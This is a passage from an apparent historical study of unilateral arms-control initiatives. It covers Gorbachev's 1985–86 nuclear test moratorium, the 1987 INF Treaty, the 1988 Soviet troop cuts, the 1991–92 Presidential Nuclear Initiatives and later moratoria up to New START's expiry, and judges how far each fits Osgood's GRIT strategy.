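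A programmed opponent keeps making concessions whatever happens, because it has no allies, generals or voters to satisfy. According to Etzioni, objections from such groups made the American government hesitate in the autumn of 1963. The experiments can suggest how a rival would respond to a sustained series of concessions, but they provide little evidence about whether a real government could keep making them.

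The prisoner's dilemma may not have been the right model of the arms race. Plous (1987), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, argued that the nuclear arms race was closer to a "perceptual dilemma", in which the two sides misjudge each other's preferences. Each side might prefer mutual disarmament to superiority but believe that its rival prefers superiority. If so, conciliation should be easier than in the experiments, because it only has to correct a mistaken belief, not persuade a player to give up a real advantage.

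In most of these games, a player who trusted the wrong opponent lost a few points and could recover in the next round. Pilisuk made his game more dangerous by adding a "sudden death" surprise attack to some versions. Players tended to attack first out of fear, even when the attack had virtually no chance of success. He also let some players request or refuse weapons inspections, and found that inspections gave them new ways to deceive each other.

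## Gorbachev's unanswered test moratorium and his later cuts, 1985–1988

From August 1985, the Soviet Union went almost 19 months without a nuclear test while the United States carried out more than 20. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, never got the joint halt he was asking for. He later signed a missile treaty that required much larger cuts from the Soviet Union than from the United States, and in December 1988 he announced large cuts in the Soviet army whatever the West did. Western policy changed slowly, and historians disagree about how much his restraint changed it and whether Western pressure had left him much choice.

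### Nineteen months without a test

Gorbachev took office in March 1985 and first proposed a joint halt to nuclear testing in private. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*, George Shultz passed on a letter of 10 June in which Gorbachev suggested a moratorium and new talks on a complete test ban. Gorbachev also wanted both countries to ratify two 1970s treaties limiting underground explosions to 150 kilotons. Much of the letter attacked the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for missile defences, which Gorbachev called a new offensive weapon. Shultz told Reagan that at first glance the letter contained nothing particularly new.

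The starting date came from a private group in Washington, which had proposed to Gorbachev's predecessor that testing halt from 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. In April, the Soviet ambassador visited the group's office with a reply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*.

On 28 July Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop testing on its own, and he announced it publicly the next day. Safronchuk (1985), a Soviet diplomat, circulated the statement at the United Nations in *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. The halt would last until 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States also stopped. It was closer to Osgood's rules than Kennedy's 1963 pledge had been, because Gorbachev named the date in advance, invited the United States to join, and committed himself to nearly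 five months of restraint even if it refused.

| Date | What Gorbachev did | What the Reagan administration did |
|---|---|---|
| July 1985 | Announced a halt from 6 August to 1 January | Refused to join, and invited Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada |
| January 1986 | Extended the halt to 31 March, as part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 | Debated the plan and went on testing |
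| March 1986 | Extended it until the next American test | Said that more tests would soon be necessary |
| May 1986 | Extended it to 6 August, in a broadcast about the Chernobyl nuclear disaster | Went on testing |
| August 1986 | Extended it to 1 January 1987 | Again rejected a moratorium |
| December 1986 | Said that Soviet tests would resume after the first American test of 1987 | Tested in February 1987 |

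The Soviet Union tested again later that February.

The moratorium caused unease in the Soviet Union. In an August 1986 report, held in the Reagan Library's *USSR* file, American analysts of Soviet broadcasts noted that Gorbachev had twice gone on television to reassure citizens who had written to him in alarm. General Nikolay Chervov, an arms control spokesman for the Soviet General Staff, said on Hungarian radio that a country that kept testing kept learning while the other fell significantly behind, but he thought the political benefits were worth it. Aleksandr Bovin, a well-known Soviet commentator, told viewers he was "not very sure that our military comrades are happy about it."

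Gorbachev could override such doubts more easily than Kennedy could. Bidgood and Revill describe how he replaced experienced foreign policy officials with people who shared his views and reorganised how the government made decisions on arms control.

### What Moscow thought it had gained

The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986) was secret, so it is better evidence of Soviet concerns about restraint than public complaints, which might have been partly for show. Seven senior officials, including the foreign minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, sent it to the Communist Party's Central Committee on 8 December 1986. They counted 23 American tests during the moratorium and warned that continuing it might harm Soviet security. They also wrote that the moratorium had been of great political importance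 even though the United States had refused to join.

The officials wanted to resume testing without losing that political gain. They proposed waiting for the first American test of 1987, so that Washington would appear responsible for ending the halt. They also proposed offering to stop again whenever the United States did. The Soviet Union would hold about as many tests in 1987 as it had before the moratorium. The officials recommended a broadcast late in the week, when Western newspapers and television covered world events most fully.

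This was very different from the abrupt Soviet resumption of 1961. A list the Russian government published in 1996 shows 23 Soviet tests in 1987, compared with 27 in 1984, so Moscow did roughly what the paper had proposed.

The paper partly confirms what Reagan's advisers suspected. It judged the moratorium by its effect on world opinion and proposed using its end to put further pressure on the United States. But it also said that the halt was weakening the Soviet Union. By that assessment, the moratorium was a signal that required more sacrifice than Kennedy's promise not to resume atmospheric tests. Gorbachev could have wanted both a joint halt and good publicity.

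### Why Washington refused

American officials remembered how the last moratorium had ended. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, later wrote that many of them were determined "never to be taken in again". In a statement of 19 December 1985, the White House cited about 40 Soviet explosions within several weeks in 1961 and said that moratoria could not be relied on to improve security (Reagan Library, 1985).

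Many officials also thought the Soviets had rushed through their tests before stopping. Reagan told reporters in August 1985 that they had "finished their tests" and that a joint halt would therefore prevent the United States from catching up. The Russian list shows only ten Soviet tests in 1985, all before the halt. The Soviets may have brought some forward, but they had been testing more slowly than in 1984.

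But the two countries were at different stages of renewing their arsenals. In 1981 Reagan had begun a programme that included the B-1 bomber, the MX missile and nuclear cruise missiles for submarines. A similar Soviet effort had started in the late 1970s and was slowing by 1985. A halt to testing would therefore have interfered more with American plans. In August 1985 Reagan said he would join a permanent ban only once the United States could match Moscow, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*. The following March he said it "wouldn't be fair" to stop before the United States had made comparable tests, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Extend A-Test Ban* reported.

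Some of the American tests were for SDI. Time described one in Nevada, code-named Goldstone, in which scientists tried to turn the energy of a nuclear explosion into an X-ray beam that could destroy a missile. Officials suspected, with some reason, that Gorbachev's moratorium was meant to stop such work. A Soviet paper prepared for the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 explained how limits on testing could hold back American directed-energy weapons. The moratorium was thus meant partly to restrain the United States as well as to reassure it.

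The administration also doubted that it could detect cheating. It accused the Soviets of violating the 1963 treaty and of probably exceeding the 150-kiloton limit. The size of an underground explosion is hard to measure from a distance because rock at different test sites carries shock waves differently, so American officials wanted to adjust their instruments to the geology of the Soviet sites. In March 1986 Gorbachev offered to let observers visit the site of any suspicious event, but Washington wanted regular inspections on both sides.

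Finally, the way Gorbachev announced the halt made it look like propaganda. Matlock wrote that when the Soviets did not expect agreement, they typically published an offer at the same time as they delivered it. A draft reply to Gorbachev in the Reagan Library's *1985 Correspondence* file expressed "regret and some surprise" at the publicity and suggested that each leader appoint someone to hold confidential talks. The aides who prepared it were also thinking about publicity, and told Reagan that the American position would look stronger in public if Gorbachev refused.

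The White House had also hurried to publicise its Nevada invitation just before Gorbachev's announcement, and the Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the invitation as a distraction. Yet *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev* (Matlock, 1985) shows that officials were already preparing it on 18 July. Each government had made a real proposal and saw the other's as a stunt, much as Osgood's account of hostile images would predict. Osgood's advice to announce each step publicly did not help here. Publicity may persuade voters and allies while making the rival's officials more suspicious. Gorbachev had raised the general idea privately seven weeks earlier, but he announced the halt only a day after his letter, which left no time for talks about the halt itself.

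Better timing or fuller inspections would probably not have produced a joint halt. A 1982 presidential directive, in the Reagan Library's *CHRON August 1985 (4)* file, called testing "indispensable to a credible nuclear deterrent" and said that a complete ban might favour the Soviet Union even if the Soviets complied. Reagan similarly decided in December 1985 that the United States would have to test as long as it depended on nuclear weapons for its security.

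The administration therefore preferred testing by both countries to a halt by both. Game theorists call this preference deadlock. Suppose the administration valued testing alone at 5 points, testing by both sides at 4, a joint halt at 2 and halting alone at 0. If *p* is the chance that the Soviet Union keeps to its halt, the United States can expect 2*p* from halting and *p* + 4 from testing. Testing is better at any value of *p*, so more trust in the Soviet Union would not have changed the decision.

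The House of Representatives disagreed with the administration and voted in early 1986 for negotiations on a test ban. National Security Council staff wrote that testing had caused some of the government's fiercest internal arguments over arms control. But the president did not want to match the kind of restraint Gorbachev had chosen.

### What the two governments did about testing

In July 1986 Gorbachev's adviser Evgeny Velikhov allowed American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to set up seismic stations around the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. The physicist von Hippel (2026), in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, calls this a dramatic demonstration of Soviet openness to verification. The access went well beyond what Khrushchev had offered in 1962. By letting in a private group, Gorbachev could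 show evidence of his restraint without waiting for the American government to agree on terms.

Official contacts moved more slowly. In a March 1986 letter opposing the House's resolution, Reagan (1986) complained that the Soviets had not replied to his proposal that testing experts meet in February. The experts first met in July and held six meetings in Geneva over the next year. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to begin full negotiations on testing.

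Scientists from each country visited the other's test site in January 1988. That summer and autumn they carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The American method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened showed the explosion's power. Each side could compare this result with its readings from distant seismic stations. Both countries ratified the two older treaties in 1990, with new provisions for checking large tests.

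The governments had found a way to monitor explosions of up to 150 kilotons, as Reagan had wanted since 1982, but had not agreed to stop them. In May 1989 the Joint Chiefs of Staff still could not identify any further limit on testing that would be consistent with national security, according to the Department of Defense's *Review of Nuclear Testing Policy* (1989). American testing ended only after Gorbachev declared another moratorium in October 1991.

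Bidgood and Revill think that the first moratorium helped revive discussion of test limits and so prepared the way for the joint experiment. This is plausible, but hard to prove. Reagan had suggested exchanging visits to test sites in 1984, before Gorbachev came to power, and the Soviets turned him down. One could therefore describe the later cooperation equally well as a delayed Soviet response to an American initiative.

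### The missile treaty of 1987

Reagan responded more favorably to Gorbachev's January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons than to the Soviet test halt. The National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) shows that the Soviet officials who drafted the plan saw almost no chance that Washington would accept it. Some of Reagan's senior advisers called it propaganda, but Reagan wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down". Abolition appealed to him, while a test ban did not, and he and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on abolition at Reykjavik before their talks broke down over SDI.

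Gorbachev then stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. His scientific advisers had told him that the Soviet Union could defeat American defences with much cheaper countermeasures. According to von Hippel, the physicist Andrei Sakharov strengthened their case in February 1987 by comparing SDI to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

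In December 1987 the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, call the agreement "hugely unequal" but say the Soviets thought it served their interests. The treaty also allowed American inspectors to visit Soviet missile bases. Although it was negotiated rather than unilateral, its terms gave the West stronger evidence of Soviet intentions than another promise could have.

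### The troop cuts of December 1988

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth of the total, within two years. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. Altogether, 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks would leave those countries. With further cuts in the European part of the Soviet Union, the total reduction across both regions would reach 10,000 tanks. He said the cuts were unilateral and separate from the Vienna talks on conventional forces.

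These cuts addressed the threat of a sudden Soviet tank attack across Central Europe, which NATO governments had feared for decades. The test moratorium had done nothing to reduce this threat. Gorbachev also promised to withdraw assault troops and river-crossing units, which an army needs more for an advance than for defence. Restoring a disbanded division would take much longer than resuming tests, and Western governments could watch the tanks leave. The Soviet Union would still have more tanks in Europe than NATO, so it kept a strong defence while giving up part of its ability to attack.

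Another difference, which may have mattered as much, was that Washington could benefit from the cuts without copying them or giving up a programme it valued. It could respond in any form, at a time that suited it. Kydd used Gorbachev's concessions in this period as an important example of costly signals.

The Soviet government carried out much of what it had announced. In 1989 Gorbachev also ordered the production of weapons and equipment to be cut by nearly 20 per cent. By 1991 the American Defense Department was reporting reductions of nearly 30 per cent in the kinds of weapons that the Soviet Union would use in a European war.

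### How Western opinion and policy changed

Public opinion moved before government policy. Within weeks of the start of the test moratorium, Time's *Disarming Tiff* reported that the Soviets had gained an unexpected advantage in public relations and that questions persisted about Washington's quick refusal. In a statistical study of great-power relations, Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman concluded that the moratorium had improved the Soviet Union's image among the American public and American allies, but they found the same change in only a few Reagan officials. After Gorbachev's 1988 speech, the New York Times compared his vision to Woodrow Wilson's Fourteen Points of 1918.

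George H. W. Bush, who became president in January 1989, was more cautious. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said the Cold War was not over and Gorbachev seemed interested in making trouble within the Western alliance. The administration spent its first months reviewing policy, while many West Germans saw less and less reason to accept new short-range nuclear missiles on their territory.

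In May 1989 Bush said the United States would move "beyond containment", its policy of resisting Soviet expansion. At a NATO summit later that month he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each keep no more than 275,000 troops in Europe outside their own territory. NATO also put off its decision on the new missiles. A treaty on conventional forces followed in November 1990.

The West therefore took nearly six months to respond with a substantial proposal, and Bush asked for much larger withdrawals from the Soviet Union than from the United States. Allies whose voters found Gorbachev convincing were also pressing him to act. Osgood had expected publicity to work partly through such pressure. The publicity may also explain why Scowcroft remained suspicious, since a leader who wanted to divide NATO might have made some of the same popular gestures.

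### Reassurance, pressure or economic weakness

The political scientist Alan Collins argued in the late 1990s that Gorbachev had followed a GRIT strategy and that it had helped end the Cold War. In his view, the Soviet Union began to weaken Western distrust by continuing the test moratorium despite American resistance.

Much of Gorbachev's record fits GRIT. He announced his steps in advance, persisted without an answer, made some steps easier to verify and moved from one field to another. But his steps did not depend on reciprocation in the way GRIT requires. The United States never matched the test halt, yet he took a much larger unilateral step in 1988. By then he had other evidence of American intentions, notably the INF Treaty and several meetings with Reagan, so the later cuts were not a response to American conduct on testing. He had also used the moratorium to press for limits on SDI,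 which Osgood's theory does not require.

Others credit American strength, arguing that Reagan's military build-up and SDI convinced Soviet leaders that they could not win the arms race, and so they gave way. Some evidence supports this view. Gorbachev repeatedly raised SDI in his letters, and Time suggested that fear of the programme had made Moscow more flexible about inspections. Without that pressure, a Soviet government might have had less reason to consider unusual offers.

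But the timing fits this explanation poorly. American pressure was intense in 1983, when the Soviet Union walked out of the missile talks and both sides grew more afraid of war. The largest unilateral concession came in 1988, after relations had improved and Congress had stopped increasing the defence budget in real terms. By then, Gorbachev's advisers had also persuaded him that SDI was less dangerous than it had seemed. If fear of American weapons drove his concessions, he should have become less willing to make them as that fear declined.

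Soviet economic weakness explains the timing better. In August 1985 Matlock wrote that the main question for Gorbachev was whether he could afford an unusually large increase in military spending without endangering an economy in "already precarious health". Disbanding divisions would free money and workers. But economic weakness did not determine the form of the cuts. Gorbachev could have kept the troops as a bargaining chip in Vienna or cut forces that mattered less to the West. The economy also explains the moratorium less well than the troop cuts, because halting underground tests saved little money compared with the cost of the army.

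Several scholars reject the choice between American pressure and Gorbachev's diplomacy. In *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999), Jason Ralph accepts that GRIT influenced how the military conflict ended but objects that the Cold War was about more than military power. Collins answered the criticism in *Reply* (1999). Forsberg argues in *Power, interests and trust* (1999) that the end of the conflict can be told as a story of growing trust. In *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective* (1999), Lebow thinks historians focus too much on Gorbachev and neglect how the conflict had been changing before him.

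Protest in the West had also already affected American policy. Wittner notes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that in April 1982 Reagan publicly told opponents of nuclear war that he was with them. Von Hippel credits the later cuts to Gorbachev, Reagan and the antinuclear movements in Europe and the United States. If Reagan's views had already begun to change, Gorbachev made his offers to a president who was more open to nuclear disarmament than the refusal of a test ban suggested.

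The case for reassurance is strongest after the INF Treaty, when the Soviet Union was removing weapons that the West feared and Western policy changed within months. It is weaker for the test moratorium, which impressed the public but did not stop the US president from testing, and which the Soviet government decided it could not continue alone. Economic need probably made Gorbachev look for ways to reduce his forces, but the reductions were reassuring because he chose to cut tanks in Central Europe, publicly and without a treaty. Americans who believed that pressure had produced the reductions could see Soviet restraint as evidence that toughness worked, and as a reason to make more demands.

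## Parallel nuclear cuts in 1991–1992 and unilateral moratoria since

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would bring home most of its short-range nuclear weapons and destroy many of them, whatever the Soviet Union did. Eight days later, Gorbachev announced cuts that matched most of Bush's. In January 1992, Bush and Boris Yeltsin, by then the leader of an independent Russia, announced further cuts. Historians call these measures the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. Bunn describes them as the fastest nuclear reductions ever and as a second success for Osgood's approach, after Kennedy's in 1963.

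### What each side gave up

Bush was mainly concerned with tactical weapons, which are meant for use on a battlefield or at sea rather than against distant cities. The American ground-launched stock included about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 warheads for the short-range Lance missile. Nobody outside the Soviet Union knew how many tactical warheads it had, and estimates for 1991 run from about 15,000 to more than 20,000. The main pledges listed by Bidgood and Revill also covered long-range forces.

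| Field | Bush, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | Destroy all short-range nuclear weapons | Destroy nuclear artillery shells, tactical missile warheads and mines; store air-defence warheads and destroy some |
| Navy | Remove tactical weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy many and store the rest | Do the same, and destroy some |
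| Bombers | Take all long-range bombers off alert | Do the same, and move their weapons into depots |
| Long-range missiles | Take off alert the missiles due for removal under START | Take 503 missiles off alert, 134 of them with multiple warheads; retire three more submarines with 48 launchers |
| New weapons | Cancel two mobile missile programmes and a short-range missile for bombers | Cancel a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers; build no more rail-mobile launchers |
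| Nuclear tests | No change | Stop for one year |

Gorbachev also promised to cut his long-range forces below the limits set by START, a treaty on long-range weapons that the two presidents had signed on 31 July.

Gorbachev did not accept every step that Bush had invited the Soviet Union to take. In particular, he did not agree to stop developing intercontinental missiles with multiple warheads. Gorbachev in turn proposed that both countries destroy all their tactical naval weapons and store the bombs and missiles of their short-range aircraft, but the United States kept some bombs in Europe. In a negotiation, either disagreement could have delayed all the other measures. Instead, each president carried out the measures he could accept and left the others for later.

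In his address to Congress on 28 January 1992, Bush limited the B-2 bomber to 20 aircraft, cancelled a small intercontinental missile and stopped making new warheads for submarine missiles. Yeltsin replied the next day that Russia would stop building two types of heavy bomber and destroy a third of its tactical naval warheads and half of its anti-aircraft missile warheads. These fractions were more precise than Gorbachev's promise to destroy "some", but Russia did not publish the totals.

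### Why the answer came so fast

In August 1991 a group of Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed within 72 hours, but the civilian leadership had temporarily lost control of the nuclear arsenal, and thousands of small warheads were spread across a country that was breaking up. Bush said in a televised address that he did not think the coup had put Americans at greater risk of attack, but that more could be done to handle and dismantle Soviet weapons safely. The START talks had taken more than nine years to produce a signed treaty. Bush could not wait that long, so he chose steps that would move the weapons to fewer and safer places if Gorbachev copied them. It is unclear whether Gorbachev shared Bush's fear about the weapons' safety.

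Each side gave up little that it still wanted. Both had largely finished modernising their long-range forces. The Gulf War had just shown how much damage American conventional weapons could do, which reduced the need for nuclear ones on the battlefield. The American navy already wanted to remove nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, privately called a planned air-launched nuclear missile "a terrible program". In the earlier payoff table, a side that held back while its rival raced got 0 instead of 2. For nuclear artillery in 1991, that loss had almost disappeared, so Bush did not need to be confident that Gorbachev would reciprocate.

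Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, was less sure. He and his staff thought tactical weapons abroad reassured American allies, though pressure was growing within NATO to remove them. He went along because Bush had plainly made up his mind.

Both governments also needed money. The American budget deficit had reached about 200 billion dollars, and Robert Gates, then Scowcroft's deputy, recalled that Bush asked whether the military could find savings that would also show that the world had changed. Vitaly Kataev, a Soviet defence industry official, estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles, or some 263 million dollars. Bidgood and Revill suggest that savings may have helped to win over doubters in Moscow. But Kataev wrote his estimate on 16 October, eleven days after the announcement, so it is not evidence of what persuaded officials.

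Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, recorded that many senior politicians and officers questioned whether the American offer was genuine. But the two presidents had good reason to trust each other. They had cooperated against Iraq after it invaded Kuwait, and in May 1991 their countries had finished destroying the missiles covered by the INF Treaty. Soviet leaders also considered scrapping all their nuclear bombers, but the defence minister, a former air force officer, refused.

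Bush also had James Collins, the senior American diplomat in Moscow, brief Gorbachev in person on the morning of the broadcast. Collins apparently left a written summary. Bush then telephoned Gorbachev to discuss the plan, and also spoke to Yeltsin and NATO leaders. Gorbachev returned the courtesy on 5 October by calling Bush an hour before going on Soviet television.

Bidgood and Revill think that this personal approach, the friendship between the leaders and the size of the cuts may all explain why Moscow did not dismiss the initiative as propaganda. Longer notice cannot be the reason, because Gorbachev had only hours, while Reagan had received a letter the day before the Soviet Union announced its test halt in July 1985. Gorbachev also had less reason for suspicion, because Bush was offering things Gorbachev had wanted for some time. The National Security Archive (2016) points out that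 the American initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier.

Like Bunn, Bidgood sees Bush's policy as an example of GRIT. The policy fits because Bush announced his steps publicly, carried them out without waiting for a promise, and went further after Gorbachev responded. But Osgood wanted a government to start small and leave the rival to choose its response, whereas Bush made his largest cuts first and listed what he hoped to get in return. Osgood was also trying to reach a hostile and frightened rival, but by September 1991 the Warsaw Pact no longer existed and the Soviet government was seeking Western help. The exchange shows how quickly friendly governments can cut weapons without a treaty, but it is weak evidence about what an initiative can do between enemies.

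### Promises without inspectors

The two sides never turned their promises on tactical weapons into a treaty or agreed on a way to verify them. Satellite images can show a missile silo or a submarine under construction, but not the number of artillery shells in a bunker. The initiatives helped prepare the way for START II, a 1993 treaty that never came into force, and for a programme in which the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. Through that programme, Americans gained some access to Russian sites but did not get a count of the warheads.

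American officials later said that Russia had not kept all its promises. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an assistant secretary of state, expressed considerable concern, particularly about weapons for Russia's ground forces. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the initiatives had been goodwill gestures, not obligations. In 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was moving tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus, which already had Russian Iskander missiles able to carry them. Gorbachev had promised to destroy the warheads for tactical missiles, so Russia had either kept some of those warheads or built new ones.

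Russia now has many more tactical nuclear weapons than the United States, and a critic could fairly say that it exploited American restraint. The United States lost little, because its armed forces had mostly wanted to be rid of the weapons they gave up. The allies whom Cheney had worried about have more reason to object. Even so, the exchange achieved Bush's aim of removing thousands of warheads from ships and forward bases as the Soviet state was losing control of them, and Russia's later conduct did not undo that.

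### From a Soviet test halt to an American law

Unlike the rest of Gorbachev's package, his one-year halt to nuclear tests drew a response from Congress rather than from Bush. Bidgood and Revill, drawing on von Hippel, report that the halt, which Yeltsin extended, prompted members of both parties to introduce a bill to stop American testing for a year.

The final law halted tests for nine months. It then allowed a small number until September 1996, mainly to check the safety of existing weapons, and none after that unless another country tested. Bush disliked it, but Congress had attached it to a spending bill he wanted, and he signed it on 2 October 1992. The United States had carried out its most recent nuclear explosion nine days earlier. President Bill Clinton extended the halt the following July and never conducted the tests the law allowed.

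Reagan had refused a similar offer for 19 months. But by 1992 the Cold War was over and the United States had few new warheads to develop, so opponents of testing in Congress had a much easier case to make. The Soviet halt also required little sacrifice, because the last Soviet test had taken place in October 1990 and Kazakhstan had closed the main test site in August 1991 after large local protests. Gorbachev was promising to continue an existing pause, but this still helped the American opponents of testing, who could now argue that their own country was preventing a mutual halt.

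Other nuclear powers followed at their own pace. France stopped testing in April 1992, carried out six more tests in 1995 and 1996, and then stopped permanently. China continued testing until July 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature that September, and all five established nuclear powers signed it. The treaty has never come into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, so restraint still depends largely on decisions each government can reverse.

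President Donald Trump cast doubt on the American moratorium in the autumn of 2025, when he ordered the Pentagon to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein explained in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025) that the Department of Energy, rather than the Pentagon, tests the weapons, and does so all the time without nuclear explosions. Some listeners thought Trump meant explosions and others thought he meant missile launches, and his senior officials did not clarify which.

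Specialists quoted in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) agreed that resuming full tests would be a mistake on military grounds alone, because other countries would follow and could then catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States has carried out more than a thousand tests and China only 45, so a halt by everyone preserves an American advantage. That advantage gives the United States a selfish reason to maintain its moratorium, but it also gives China a reason to cheat.

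American officials now accuse China of conducting small nuclear tests, which it could muffle in underground cavities, the method that worried American officials in 1959. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the United States blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives in the autumn of 2026 to imitate such a test and learn how to detect one. The two governments have also discussed the accusations quietly on the sidelines of international meetings. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October that the United States was pressing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. Bunn had suggested in 2023 that the United States invite Chinese or Russian experts to monitor its own experiments, which it could do without waiting for an exchange of visits.

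For more than thirty years, Russia and the United States have matched each other's halt to full-scale testing. The dispute is over explosions too small for outsiders to identify with confidence, as it was during the 1958 moratorium.

### India and Pakistan since 1998

India tested several nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998 and then declared a moratorium. Pakistan did not accept a halt that left India as the only tested nuclear power in the region. It tested its own devices on 28 and 30 May and declared a moratorium in June. Both moratoria have lasted through a war in 1999 and several later crises, without a treaty between the two countries or agreed inspections.

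Each government therefore answered the other's restraint, but only after Pakistan had matched India's tests. The halt has put India at a disadvantage because it has not retested its hydrogen bomb. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a scientist who had helped to run the 1998 tests, said that the bomb had produced much less power than its designers intended and that India should test again. Successive governments have not done so. A new Indian test would bring international sanctions and free Pakistan to resume testing. Foreign seismic stations would detect any test by either country that was large enough to be useful.

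The moratoria have not led to wider arms control. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Rabia Akhtar observes that they exist alongside a rapid build-up of nuclear and conventional forces. She thinks unilateral steps in South Asia are useful mainly because they gain time and make one part of the rivalry predictable, even if no negotiation follows. By that standard, the moratoria have worked for 28 years. They have probably also kept both countries from perfecting larger warheads, though not from building more of the kinds they already had.

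### Russia's offer on medium-range missiles, 2019–2025

The INF Treaty of 1987 collapsed after the United States accused Russia of building a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range the treaty banned. Russia denied this and displayed the missile to foreign officials in January 2019, but most NATO governments paid little attention. On 1 February Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. Putin said the next day that Russia would not deploy medium-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there.

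Putin followed this up more thoroughly than Gorbachev had in 1985. In September 2019 he wrote personally to the leaders of several dozen countries and to the heads of NATO and the European Union. In October 2020 he extended the offer to the disputed missile in European Russia and said he was ready for mutual inspections. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian missile specialist, writes in the same annex that Washington showed no interest in discussing the moratorium until early 2022; Russia invaded Ukraine that February.

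NATO objected that Russia had already deployed the missiles it was promising not to deploy. If so, the offer would have left Russia as the only side with such missiles. A halt can reassure a rival only if both sides agree on what each has already deployed, and after years of accusations Russia and NATO did not. Inspections of the disputed missile might have helped, but Russia proposed them only after the treaty had ended.

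The United States developed its own missiles in this class and sent some abroad temporarily. On 4 August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium. It had already fired an Oreshnik, a new medium-range ballistic missile, at Ukraine in November 2024. In December 2025 it stationed the system in Belarus.

Stefanovich argues that the moratorium still slowed the arms race in Europe, because Russia made no large deployment of such missiles between 2019 and the middle of 2025. He also mentions another possible explanation, that Russian industry could not build them in quantity. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right, and NATO would dispute that there was no large deployment. The offer may have delayed a large deployment in Europe by up to six years, but NATO governments made no matching promise.

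### The American pledge on anti-satellite tests, 2022

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the earth. Such tests leave thousands of fragments in orbit, where they can damage other spacecraft. Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites in this way five months earlier. The American promise did not cover other ways of attacking satellites, and the United States could keep its missiles.

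Allies including Canada, Japan, Germany and Britain joined quickly. In December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution in favour of such pledges, with 155 countries in support. Sarah Erickson, another contributor to the annex, counts 54 companies in 17 countries that have endorsed the idea. In 2025 Italy suggested making the commitment legally binding.

Russia and China voted against the resolution and have made no such promise. Their diplomats objected that the United States had already tested its weapons and was giving up nothing it needed. The objection had some merit, since an American ship had shot down a satellite in 2008. Reagan had made much the same complaint about Gorbachev's test moratorium. Russia and China also preferred their own proposals for a wider ban on weapons in space, and every year since 2014 Russia has put forward a pledge not to be the first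 to place weapons there.

Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, gives a further reason in the annex. He thinks that at a time of intense rivalry, Moscow and Beijing are more likely to oppose a sensible measure if Washington proposes it than if a third country does. He wants Washington to give up the credit and encourage developing countries to take the lead. Osgood gave nearly the opposite advice, because he wanted the rival to see each step as part of the first side's new policy. Zhao's method may win more votes, but a rival that does not know Washington is behind a proposal will learn little from it about American intentions.

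The two countries whose restraint mattered most ignored the American pledge not to conduct anti-satellite tests that scatter debris. They also had little opportunity to exploit it, because the pledge does not make American satellites any easier to destroy. If either country carries out another destructive test, radar will show the fragments within hours. The pledge has therefore put the United States at very little disadvantage, and it has given other countries an agreed description of the conduct they object to.

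### The New START limits after February 2026

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. During the war in Ukraine, Russia stopped cooperating with the treaty's inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep to the limits. On 22 September 2025, with the treaty due to expire in February 2026, Putin offered to respect the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. That condition makes the offer closer to Schelling's approach than to GRIT.

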